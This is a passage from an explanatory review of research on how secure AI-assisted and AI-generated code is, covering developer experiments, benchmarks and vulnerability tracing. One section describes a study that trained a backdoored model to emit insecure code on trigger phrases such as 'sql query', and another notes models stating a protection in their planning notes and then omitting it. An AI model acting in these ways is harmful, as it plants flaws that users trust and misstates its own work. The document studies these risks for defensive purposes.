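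Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot added no security risk compared with working alone. That is true of each individual solution, but the number of working OAuth programs doubled with Copilot, and all of them had security flaws. A developer who can't get a program to work won't release it, so an assistant could increase the amount of insecure software in use without making any single program less secure. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because developers outside it have more time and may get help from colleagues.

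The researchers' standard was also demanding. For example, a desktop program has to include its own secret, so a determined user may be able to extract that secret however the developer stores it. "Not fully secure" therefore covers a wide range, from missing a safeguard to accepting any certificate.

### What happened when someone asked about security

Although participants knew that security counted, only seven of the 44 mentioned it to Copilot. Five of them copied the wording from the task description. The other two asked about security deliberately, and both rated their own security knowledge as high or very high.

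One of them, C9, had a working OAuth program and asked Copilot to review it "from a security perspective". Copilot's recommendations included encrypted storage for credentials. C9 then finished the task without making any changes.

Participant D6 began the connection task by telling Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer still contained all three connection misuses, including code that accepted every certificate, with a warning to replace that code before real use. When D6 asked it to double-check the security, Copilot restored the normal certificate check.

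To test whether such a request would have helped the others, Mousavi and colleagues reopened the 38 surviving chat histories and added one message asking Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". On the connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 cases where the TLS version was outdated or unspecified, and the only case where the code accepted every certificate. It added the missing name check in only 42% of cases. In 45% of the rest, it mentioned the problem but didn't fix it.

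The same message helped the OAuth programs much less. Copilot advised against keeping secrets in files but could not remove secrets that developers had already put there. For saved tokens, it suggested hidden files or stricter file permissions, which would not stop an attacker with full control of the computer. It did not mention the state value, PKCE or the authentication of the service provider.

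The researchers added these messages after the experiment, so the figures measure what Copilot could do when asked. Developers might have made less use of its answers, as C9 did.

Participants also rated whether they had solved each task securely. The numbers who agreed or strongly agreed moved in opposite directions on the two tasks:

| Task | Thought their solution secure, without Copilot | Thought their solution secure, with Copilot |
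|---|---|---|
| Connection | 17 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| OAuth | 14 of 22 | 17 of 22 |

On the OAuth task, participants were less confident without Copilot, perhaps partly because 12 people's programs did not fully work. Participants explicitly said their solution was insecure eight times without Copilot and three times with it, but Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on the self-assessments. Most people in both conditions believed insecure code was secure.

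### Related experiments without a clean comparison

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, asked 21 students and 80 freelancers to write code that stores passwords. They told some participants to use AI, some to store the passwords securely and some to do both, and gave the rest neither instruction. Anyone could use AI without being told to, so the experiment mainly compares instructions. Among the freelancers, the instruction to store passwords securely significantly improved the results, and also telling them to use AI did not weaken that effect. Those given both instructions scored higher than participants who did not use AI. Some of that gap may reflect differences in who chose to avoid AI and who had been told to store passwords securely.

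ChatGPT first recommended the slow hashing function bcrypt to one student and gave secure example code. The student couldn't get the library to work and told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible. ChatGPT then gave the student insecure code that used SHA-256, a fast hashing function, without a salt. A salt is a random value that makes identical passwords produce different hashes. The student used the insecure version.

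Other researchers have tested deliberately manipulated assistants. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* studied 30 professionals, and according to Jost and colleagues, those with a manipulated tool were more likely to write insecure code. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, used a manipulated ChatGPT in a password task with 76 freelancers. Such experiments can show whether people notice planted flaws, but not how often an ordinary assistant leads people to write insecure code.

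### No controlled experiment yet on coding agents

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of the security of developers' code with and without a coding agent. The closest evidence is *SWE-chat* (2026), an observational study of real sessions with coding agents that used the scanner Semgrep to look for vulnerabilities in the resulting changes. "Vibe-coded" changes, where the agent did nearly all the writing, introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes that people wrote alone and 3.2 times the rate of changes that people and agents wrote together.

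These differences are much larger than any in the experiments. But the developers chose which work to give to an agent. They may have handed over whole web features, which offer more opportunities for the flaws a scanner recognises, and kept small corrections for themselves. People who let an agent write everything may also already care less about security. Random assignment would deal with both problems, and it is feasible with experienced developers. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues that gave open-source developers AI tools, but report only its result for speed.

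### Why the experiments disagree

Egli and Balebako blame much of the disagreement in this field on differences in method. The five main experiments, counting Stanford's, did differ in almost every respect:

| Experiment | Participants | Tool | Tasks | Security with the assistant | Confidence with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Chat panel with codex-davinci-002 | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Probably worse (pooled p = 0.056) | Higher; no test reported |
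| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Code completion with code-cushman-001 | Shopping list in C | Severe flaws per line at most 10% more frequent (p = 0.04; 0.06 for code passing tests) | Not reported |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly graduate students | GitHub Copilot | Sign-in and transactions in C | No significant difference | Higher on the harder problem |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers from a freelance platform | Gemini, free and paid | Website with user accounts in Python | Slightly better, not significant | Slightly higher; no test reported |
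| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | GitHub Copilot with GPT-4o | Encrypted connection and Gmail access in Java | No significant difference; no solution fully secure | No significant difference |

Chance probably explains only part of the difference between the two experiments' estimates, though they measured different things. Stanford's pooled odds ratio was about 0.53 (95% interval 0.28 to 1.02). In Jost and colleagues' model, the odds of avoiding a flaw were 1.31 times the control group's with free Gemini (0.88 to 1.93) and 1.54 times with paid Gemini (1.06 to 2.25, before correcting for multiple comparisons).

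Differences between the tasks may partly explain these results. An assistant tends to repeat common code, so it should help where the common solution is safe and developers would otherwise do worse. Password hashing in the website experiment fits this pattern. In Stanford's encryption task, the assistant often led inexperienced people to use trivial ciphers. Where most public code lacks a protection, as Mousavi and colleagues suspect for OAuth, both assistants and unaided developers may leave it out.

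The programming language matters because it affects how many mistakes people make without help. In C, both groups made so many mistakes that a moderate effect would be hard to see. How security is measured can even change the direction of a result, as the per-line and per-function counts in the shopping-list experiment show. In the website experiment, hardly anyone avoided all five flaws, so a strict pass-or-fail measure would have hidden the benefit for password storage.

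Most of the researchers also judged security only in code that worked, which is reasonable because nobody can attack a program that doesn't run. But this can distort the comparison. If an assistant helps weaker developers finish, the assisted group's results include their code, while the control group's results leave out similar developers who didn't finish. This makes the assistant look worse for security than it is.

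The models also changed. The one experiment that points clearly towards harm used a 2022 model, and the experiments with Gemini and GPT-4o found none. This doesn't establish that better models solved the problem, because no later experiment gave Stanford's tasks to developers with a newer model. The shopping-list experiment used a model of the same generation as Stanford's and also found no clear harm, so the tasks may explain as much of the difference as the models do.

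## Why do developers accept insecure suggestions and feel sure of them?

Many developers in these experiments wrote insecure code and believed it was secure. Research on how people work with assistants suggests four reasons: developers assume that working code is secure, they don't ask for security, they check more code than they write, and the assistant's answers sound confident. The evidence for these reasons varies a lot. Developers also overrate code they write alone, so the assistant isn't necessarily to blame for their overconfidence.

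### Working code passes for safe code

Running a suggestion immediately shows a developer whether it works, but usually not whether it is secure. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues tested what happens when a suggestion works but is unsafe. They trained an open model on insecure examples until it produced insecure code whenever a request contained certain ordinary terms, such as "sql query".

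They then gave three short Python tasks to 30 professional developers from three companies, 12 of whom worked in cybersecurity. Ten developers used the altered model to generate code from a description, ten used it for code completion, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers did not reveal that they had altered the tools.

The first task was to encrypt social security numbers. The tool suggested a fixed key, which anyone who reads the code can copy, and a mode called ECB, which reveals patterns because it encrypts identical blocks of text identically. For a database search, it suggested code open to SQL injection. For looking up a website's internet address, it suggested code that let a user run extra commands on the computer.

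| Flaw | Code generation: had the flaw | Took it from the tool | Code completion: had the flaw | Took it from the tool | No tool: had the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 | 9 | 8 of 10 | 4 | 4 of 9 |
| ECB mode | 8 of 10 | 8 | 3 of 10 | 3 | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 9 | 8 of 10 | 3 | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 | 7 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 of 10 |

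Across the four flaws, people who generated code accepted the insecure suggestion in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 13 of 40 for people who used code completion. The groups were small, and because the researchers planted the flaws, these rates don't apply to ordinary assistants.

Most people in the code generation group skimmed the suggestion, ran it and submitted it if the output was right. Four of the ten were not confident that they understood it. The cybersecurity specialists did no better overall. Most knew about the dangers but said they focused on getting the program to work because time was short.

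The developers without a tool also mostly checked whether their code worked, but they had copied from better sources. Four of them found the same web page, whose encryption example used a random key and a secure mode. Eight avoided command injection because the function they chose is safe by default, though none had considered the relevant setting. When developers judge code by whether it works, its security depends on the source. On the database task, developers without a tool ended up with insecure code this way just as often as those with one.

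A little probability shows why a passing test should not reassure anyone about security:

odds that code is secure after it passes = odds before × P(passes | secure) / P(passes | insecure)

If secure and insecure code work equally often, seeing the code work doesn't change the odds that it is secure. But secure code often has more parts that can go wrong, so code that works the first time can be less likely to be secure. Suppose secure code works on the first attempt 60% of the time and insecure code 90% of the time. Code that had a 50% chance of being secure before it was run has a 40% chance after it works.

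Two participants accepted insecure code after running into errors. One tried to create a fresh key, got errors and settled for a fixed key. The other had chosen a secure encryption mode, but accepted ECB, an insecure one, while trying to resolve an unrelated error.

Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, about nine in ten of them students, on why they trusted or distrusted these tools. Of the 44 who explained their trust in code generation, 28 said the code worked correctly. Of the 140 who explained their distrust, 112 said the code was wrong or did not fit their needs. Only three people in the whole survey mentioned security.

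### Security was never in the request

Developers tend to compare an answer with what they asked for. Someone who asks for a login page and gets one that works has no obvious reason to be dissatisfied. Participants rarely asked for security in the Stanford experiment or in Mousavi and colleagues' study of professionals, even though the professionals knew that security counted.

For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and AI tools, then watched 14 of them use Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The researchers grouped the engineers by whether they had started work before 2022, in 2022–2023 or later.

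Participants could choose to write the part of a website that updates a user's profile, set up a new project, or fix an upload function that mixed up different users' files. The instructions did not mention security, but the interview had just covered it.

None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt, according to the paper's abstract and main results, though another passage implies that two did. Only two participants caught a security flaw that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the agent's code took the user's identity from the incoming request instead of the login session, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included attacks that overwhelm a site with traffic.

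Some of the engineers had named common flaws in the interview but still left security out of their prompts, so ignorance can't fully explain the omission. The researchers blame the tools' design, which encourages people to describe what a program should do. The engineers may also have expected the agent to handle security or planned to check it later.

Assistants sometimes bring up security without being asked. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examined real conversations between developers and ChatGPT and found 102 that mentioned security. ChatGPT raised it unprompted in 69 of them, mostly as a general reminder. In 14 of those 69, the developer asked a follow-up question about it. One developer, who had just learned that prepared statements prevent SQL injection, asked ChatGPT to rewrite the code with them.

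### From writing code to checking it

Bappy and colleagues argue that assistants have moved security thinking from writing to reviewing, so that developers react to flaws instead of preventing them. An engineer who writes the profile update by hand has to decide where the user's identity comes from. A reviewer sees working code from the agent that already takes the identity from one source, and has to notice that there were other options. One participant said that with AI tools, "security considerations take a backseat in my head".

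Other studies also find that developers' time shifts from writing code to working with the AI. Mozannar and colleagues, cited by Robbes and colleagues, observed 21 programmers, who spent 22% of their time evaluating suggestions and 14% writing code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) analysed 84 hours of screen recordings. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing.

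Spotting flaws in finished code is difficult even for people who know a flaw is there. Oh and colleagues showed their survey respondents two short pieces of code and asked which lines were vulnerable. About 41% found the flaw in how one program handled its key, 18% found the encryption flaw in the other, and 8% found both, although 82% had reported some experience in computer security. Ordinary review is harder because nobody tells the reviewer that the code has a flaw.

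*Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030*, a 2024 paper on security principles, warns that the shift from writing code to setting tasks may be premature, because developers already find it hard to write secure code themselves. Professionals seem to share some of this concern. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 35 surveys, notes that they worry about losing core skills while prompting and checking become new ones.

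There is much less evidence that this shift weakens security. A study of 15 people can show that professionals who know about a danger sometimes leave it out of their prompts, and it can suggest why, but it can't measure how common this is. If 19% of all engineers normally mentioned security, there would still be about a 5% chance, (1 − 0.19)¹⁴, that none of 14 would do so, so finding none doesn't rule out a share that high. This calculation also assumes a random sample, whereas the researchers recruited people partly through personal contacts.

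The study also cannot establish the change described in its title. No participant did a task without AI, so the evidence for an earlier habit of prevention comes from participants' memories and older research. The researchers also report that the experience groups did not predict who would catch flaws. But no participant had more than five years' experience, and only two people caught any flaws, so the study could hardly have detected a difference. The grouping is also doubtful, because the paper's table lists two people in the pre-2022 group as having only two years' experience.

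### Distrust and confident answers

Many developers are already suspicious of AI suggestions, so too much trust doesn't fully explain why they accept insecure ones, and more suspicion may not help. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals with an average of almost 15 years in the industry, and read 190 relevant Reddit posts and comments. Most of the professionals distrusted the security of AI suggestions, and one said, "I would never rely on ChatGPT for security."

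Many developers nevertheless used assistants for security work, such as finding vulnerabilities or working out how someone might attack a system, and almost all used them to write code. They relied on checking to make this safe. Almost everyone read the code first, many then ran it, and about half also mentioned review by colleagues. Their distrust of the assistants on security led them to check the code, but most were more concerned with whether it worked than with whether it was secure.

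Some developers interviewed between July 2023 and March 2024 also thought that short pieces of code were too small to matter, although one line is enough to select the insecure ECB encryption mode. Many worried that *other* developers would trust AI blindly. Few had encountered security problems in their own work, but they may not have looked for them, and they may have exaggerated how carefully they check code.

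A confident tone could make flaws harder to notice. Some of Klemmer and colleagues' participants complained that assistants always sound sure, even when wrong, and many found wrong suggestions hard to recognise. An engineer in the 15-person study likewise said that "sometimes it says garbage very confidently".

That is evidence of what people find frustrating, but it doesn't show that a confident tone changes what they accept. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model after seeing several answers that disagreed. This suggests that a single polished answer may hide uncertainty, but the experiment did not involve security reviews. None of these studies tested the effect of tone directly by giving developers the same flawed code with either a confident or a hesitant explanation.

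Developers' stated trust in a tool can also be a poor predictor of how they use it. In Oh and colleagues' survey, 51% said they often or always trusted code completion, but only 12% said the same about code generation. Yet in the experiment, developers accepted insecure suggestions from the code generation tool two and a half times as often as from the completion tool.

Another explanation is that the order in which people see possible solutions may matter as much as how confidently those solutions are presented. The survey and the experiment had different participants, but the way they worked suggests this. The completion tool was little help at the start, so most people searched the web and already had code in mind when a suggestion appeared. The generation tool gave them a complete answer at once. One developer avoided it on her last task because she feared she would think its code "was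 the only way to go".

### Misjudging an assistant's effect on speed

Security is hard to judge because developers rarely get feedback on it. Becker and colleagues at the research organisation METR found that experienced developers also misjudged speed, which should be easier to judge because it can be timed.

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks and predicted how long each would take, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They predicted that AI would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

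These developers could predict how long tasks would take reasonably well. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, both with and without AI. But the developers misjudged how much difference AI made, which requires comparing a completed task with how it would have gone otherwise. Developers who wonder whether an assistant made their code safer have to make the same comparison, without a measure as simple as time. The trial did not measure security, so it supports only the general point that people can use a tool for hours and still misjudge its effect.

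The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these data unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30–50% held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The true gains were probably larger. METR concludes in its *February 2026 progress report* that newer models do speed developers up.

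Self-reports should still be read with caution. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated how much more valuable their work had become, and seven claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work from two of the seven and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

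People can also underestimate how much a tool helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which freelancers with GitHub Copilot completed a short, self-contained task in 56% less time but guessed they had saved about 35%.

### Overconfidence without an assistant

Developers also overrate the security of code they write alone, as most of Mousavi and colleagues' participants did. Finding that people are overconfident with an assistant therefore does not show that the assistant made them so. These invented numbers for two groups of 100 developers show the difference:

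| Group | Secure code, believed secure | Secure code, doubted | Insecure code, believed secure | Insecure code, doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an assistant | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| With an assistant | 32 | 8 | 48 | 12 |

A study of the assisted group alone would find that 48 of the 60 people with insecure code felt sure of it. That sounds like strong evidence against the assistant, but 40 of 60 felt the same without one. A simple measure of a group's overconfidence is:

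overconfidence = share who believe their code is secure − share whose code is secure

Overconfidence is 70% − 40% = 30 percentage points without the assistant and 80% − 40% = 40 points with it. The assistant adds 10 points to overconfidence that was already large.

Overconfidence could increase by the same amount without any change in confidence. If 70% of each group believed their code was secure, but only 30% of the assisted group's code was secure, overconfidence would again be 40 points with the assistant. A study therefore has to measure both confidence and actual security in each group.

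Few studies have compared how confident developers are in their code's security with and without AI. Oh and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that they understood their code, not whether they thought it was secure. Participants without a tool were the least confident on the encryption task but the most confident on the other two. The 15-person study had no group without AI for comparison.

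Mousavi and colleagues measured both how secure participants' solutions were and whether participants believed they were secure. None of the solutions was fully secure, so they measured overconfidence as the share of participants who believed theirs was. Copilot had no significant effect on that share.

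## How secure is the code that current models write?

Overconfidence does more damage if the code often has flaws. When testers give current models tasks that could lead to a particular security flaw, without mentioning security, the models write that flaw in nearly 40% of answers. The best models do so in just over 25%. Testers choose these tasks because they are risky, so the rates don't measure the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable. Estimating that share would require evidence from real projects, which is much more limited.

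### From Copilot in 2021 to the models of 2026

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) was the first large test. It gave GitHub Copilot 89 scenarios, mostly short unfinished programs that could be completed either safely or with a known type of flaw. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced were vulnerable. The model behind that version of Copilot has long been retired, so the figure doesn't describe current models. Most later tests still use the same design, giving a model a risky task and checking the answer for one particular flaw.

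Veracode runs the best-known current series of tests. In summer 2026, it gave 11 new models 80 tasks in several programming languages, without asking for secure code, and checked the answers with static analysis. According to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the average security pass rate was 56%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%. Nearly all the code compiled. Veracode tested the models alone, without the tools, safeguards or human review that might accompany a coding agent.

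In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since 2025. The average had reached 62%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first place with 73%. Veracode said this broke a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. If the autumn test also had 80 tasks, each was worth 1.25 percentage points, so the record rose by less than one task in a year.

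OpenAI's best score fell from 72% to 68%, then rose to 73%. Anthropic's progress looks clearer. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in the summer. Its successor scored 11 points higher.

### Safe habits and hard cases

The average hides very large differences between flaws. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, sets out Veracode's pass rates for each of the four it tests:

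| Flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Models usually get the first two right, probably because the safe version is a familiar pattern, such as a prepared statement for a database command. On cross-site scripting tasks, more than four in five answers fail, even though the remedy is often simple too. A JavaScript program can put a visitor's text on a page through "innerHTML", which treats the text as part of the page's code, or through "textContent", which only displays it. Learning to prefer "textContent" doesn't require understanding the attack.

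Log injection is harder to avoid by habit. An attacker who can get a line break and a fake entry into a program's log can mislead whoever reads it. To prevent this, the programmer has to know which values came from users and follow them through the program to the log. The pass rate for log injection has stayed around 12% in every round of Veracode's tests.

Vonk also noticed that the figures are inconsistent. The simple average of the four rates rose by only about one point, from 49% to 50%, while the overall score rose by six. Weighting the flaws differently can't explain the difference, because none of the four rates rose by more than three points. The summer figures are also inconsistent. Coding-specialised models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, and no weighted average of the two gives the reported 56%.

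One possible explanation is that the breakdowns include older models and the overall scores don't, which would mean the table understates how well the newest models do. Veracode also tested 18 models in October instead of 11, so part of the six-point gain may come from the change in which models it tested. Models have probably improved since the summer, but it is uncertain by how much.

### Working code and secure code

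Another 2026 study tested whether the code worked as well as whether it was secure. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report gave 200 tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026). Depending on the model, 83–95% of the answers worked, compared with 44–61% for an earlier generation. Only 24–36% both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose.

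The security company Checkmarx paid for the study, though it says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Checkmarx and Veracode both sell security testing, so they benefit when AI-written code looks dangerous, but that doesn't make their figures wrong. Kabanov used two existing benchmarks that others can run, which makes his results easier to check than Veracode's.

The figures from the two studies look far apart partly because they divide by different things. Suppose a model answers 100 requests. Ninety answers work, and 30 of those are also secure. The other ten don't work and happen not to contain the flaw. All of these percentages describe the same model:

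| What someone might report | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that work and are secure | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Working answers that are secure | 30 / 90 | 33% |
| Working answers that are vulnerable | 60 / 90 | 67% |
| Answers without the flaw, working or not | 40 / 100 | 40% |

Veracode's security pass rate is closest to the last row, because code passes if it lacks the flaw, whether or not it works. The second row is often the most relevant to developers, who tend to throw away code that doesn't work and keep the rest.

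The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Suppose an older model produced 50 working answers out of 100, of which 25 were secure. The newer model in the table produces more answers that are both working and secure, 30, but these are only a third of its working answers, compared with half for the older model. A developer who keeps whatever works would end up with a larger share of vulnerable code after upgrading.

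Something like this may be happening, since correctness has risen much faster than security. In one of Kabanov's tests, the model with the most correct answers came last for security. Ignorance doesn't fully explain the failures either. When asked directly, models could often name the right protection, and in several cases a model described it in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. (The study also tried asking for security, which helped a little.)

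### Tests that attack the code

Researchers, mostly at universities, have built benchmarks that run generated code and attack it. In BaxBench, from 2025, models write the server side of a web application for each of 392 tasks. The benchmark tests whether each application works, then runs attacks that security experts prepared. In the original results, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working applications, averaged across models.

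SecRepoBench has 318 tasks from 27 existing C and C++ projects. In each task, the model must replace code removed from a place where the project once had a memory flaw. The benchmark runs the project's own tests to check whether the new code works, and the input that triggered the original flaw to check whether the flaw is back.

SusVibes is closest to the way people use coding agents. Its 200 tasks are feature requests from open-source projects, and in each case the human programmer's version turned out to be vulnerable. In the original paper, from December 2025, an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the tasks and secure, working code for 10.5%, so about one in six of its working solutions was secure.

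Companies have since replaced the models that got those scores. Kabanov's scores with newer models are higher, but he used CyberSecEval, which asks for short pieces of code, as well as SusVibes. Lagonsin doesn't give separate results for the two benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better models.

### What a failure rate measures

Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) reviewed 24 studies in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*. The studies reported both improvements and risks, with no standard way of measuring either. Besides the choice of denominator, two differences matter most for security.

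One is the choice of tasks, since all of the tests above use tasks that invite a flaw. This is sensible because a request to change a button's colour, for example, wouldn't test security. Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks, and ten of them invite a flaw. A model that fails 38% of the time on those ten would write vulnerable code in about four tasks, or only 4% of the project. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and the chance that the project has none of these flaws is less than 1% (0.62¹⁰) if the failures are independent.

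The other difference is how a test identifies vulnerable code. Static analysis can report a flaw that nobody could exploit, for instance because another part of the program already removes dangerous characters from the input. It can also fail to detect that a protection is missing, such as a limit on failed logins. A successful attack is much better evidence because it proves that the flaw is real, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the code is secure, since a different attack might have worked. Benchmarks that use attacks will therefore tend to undercount flaws, while static analysis can overcount or undercount them.

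Frameworks and languages also make a difference. Veracode's pass rate for Java was 31% in October, compared with 57–64% for the other three languages.

### Do people make the same mistakes?

A failure rate of 38% would matter less if people did just as badly on the same tasks, but Veracode doesn't report a human score. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan compared Copilot with human developers in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2023). They collected 153 places in C and C++ projects where a developer had introduced a vulnerability and someone had later repaired it. They removed the vulnerable code and asked Copilot to fill the gap.

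In 153 cases where developers had written vulnerable code, Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code about 33% of the time and the repaired code about 25% of the time. In the rest, it wrote something else, which may or may not have been secure. Copilot therefore seems to have done better than the developers in these cases.

But the comparison is unfair to the developers, because it includes only the places where they failed. Suppose a developer and an assistant each make a mistake in 100 of 1,000 places, independently of each other. Among the 100 places where the developer went wrong, the assistant will have made a mistake in about ten, so it appears ten times safer although the two are equally good. The comparison leaves out the roughly 90 places where only the assistant failed. SusVibes has the same limitation, so an agent's low score there is more worrying, but it still doesn't show that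 agents are worse than people.

Copilot may also have seen some of this code in training, in its vulnerable form, its repaired form or both. Asare and colleagues found that Copilot was more likely to write vulnerable code where the original vulnerability was older.

The controlled experiments with developers avoid this selection problem. Most found no clear difference in security, and unaided developers also left many flaws.

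### Code that developers kept

Tests of models show what code developers might be offered, but not what code they keep. Fu, Liang and colleagues studied code that developers had kept by searching GitHub for snippets that people had labelled as coming from Copilot or one of two similar tools (*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, 2025). They checked 733 snippets with static analysis and found at least one security weakness in about 30% of the Python snippets and 24% of the JavaScript snippets.

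These rates are lower than the 40% Pearce and colleagues found, as one would expect for ordinary code rather than tasks designed to invite flaws. Developers may also have corrected or rejected some of the worst suggestions. But most people never label their AI-written code, and those who do may not be typical. The study also has no matching set of human-written snippets from the same projects, so it can't show whether the tools made the code any worse.

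### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

A weakness in a forgotten practice project harms nobody. A group at Georgia Tech therefore starts with flaws that someone has found and reported in published software, many of which have an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of such flaws. The group's tracker, Vibe Security Radar, works backwards from each report:

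1. It finds the change that repaired the vulnerability.
2. It looks up which earlier change had last touched the repaired lines.
3. It checks that earlier change for signs of any of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author note or a bot's email address.
4. If it finds one, a language model judges whether the change really introduced the vulnerability.

By April 2026, the group had confirmed 74 cases, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*. It rated 14 of them critical and 25 high. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March.

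Some of the cases closely resemble the mistakes in the experiments. In one case listed by Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw didn't check symbolic links when it saved files, so an attacker could overwrite files outside the permitted area. Participants in the Stanford experiment made much the same mistake with "/safedir". In another case, anyone could become an administrator of the program MyTube by registering a passkey, a replacement for a password, without logging in first.

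By 24 March, the tracker had found 78 cases among 46,831 reports, or about 0.2%. It could trace a fix for only 24% of the reports, and the cases made up about 0.7% of those. Even that share is a minimum, because the tracker can't detect AI-written code if the AI tool left no marks or someone removed them. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, partly because they leave the clearest marks.

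The rise from January to March is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Agents were writing more code, so the number of flaws would have grown even if the code had been just as safe as before. A single program can also have a large effect on the count. Five of the ten most recent cases on the tracker's front page were in OpenClaw, which many people had started using and researchers had good reason to examine.

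The tracing can also go wrong, because the last change to a line may only have moved or reformatted it. Omissions are especially hard to trace. A missing check has no line of its own, so the tracker has to rely on the code around the place where someone later added it. A co-author note also covers the whole change, including any lines a person wrote. The tracker also can't show whether a developer working alone would have made the same mistake.

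Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, is concerned that if millions of developers use the same few models, the same mistake may appear in thousands of unrelated projects. Counting cases doesn't capture this risk. An attacker who finds the mistake once can search for it everywhere else. Human programmers also repeat each other's mistakes, often by copying from the same web pages, but a popular model could spread one mistake much further.

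### Before and after adopting agents

Researchers can also approach the problem of attribution by following whole projects over time. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied 518 GitHub projects that had started using coding agents, mostly in mid-2025, and matched them with similar projects that had not. They compared how much each group had changed, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

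Suppose that warnings from static analysis rise from 100 to 130 in the projects with agents, and from 100 to 110 in the others. Some increase would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the agents is

(130 / 100) / (110 / 100) ≈ 1.18

or 18% more warnings than expected. The real estimates were close to this. Warnings rose by about 18% in projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, and by 19% in projects that already used an AI code editor. The second group was small, and its increase could be due to chance. Code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 35% and 43%.

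The warnings cover many kinds of problem besides security, so an 18% rise doesn't mean 18% more vulnerabilities. Complicated code is harder to review, which could let more flaws through, but the researchers did not measure that.

Some projects in the comparison group may have used code completion or unmarked agents, which would make the estimated effects too small. In the projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was higher than expected two months before the first visible work by an agent. Other changes in those projects may therefore have caused some of the increase, so the estimates could also be too large.

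## Which libraries, languages and services do assistants choose?

AI coding assistants often decide which language, libraries and outside services their code uses. When a request doesn't specify these, models tend to pick from a few popular options. Models from 2023 and 2024 relied heavily on Python and its best-known libraries. Coding agents from 2026 choose newer products, and they increasingly write small features themselves instead of adding a product. Several models also choose their own maker's services more often than other models choose those services, especially when working as agents.

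### Python and a few dozen libraries

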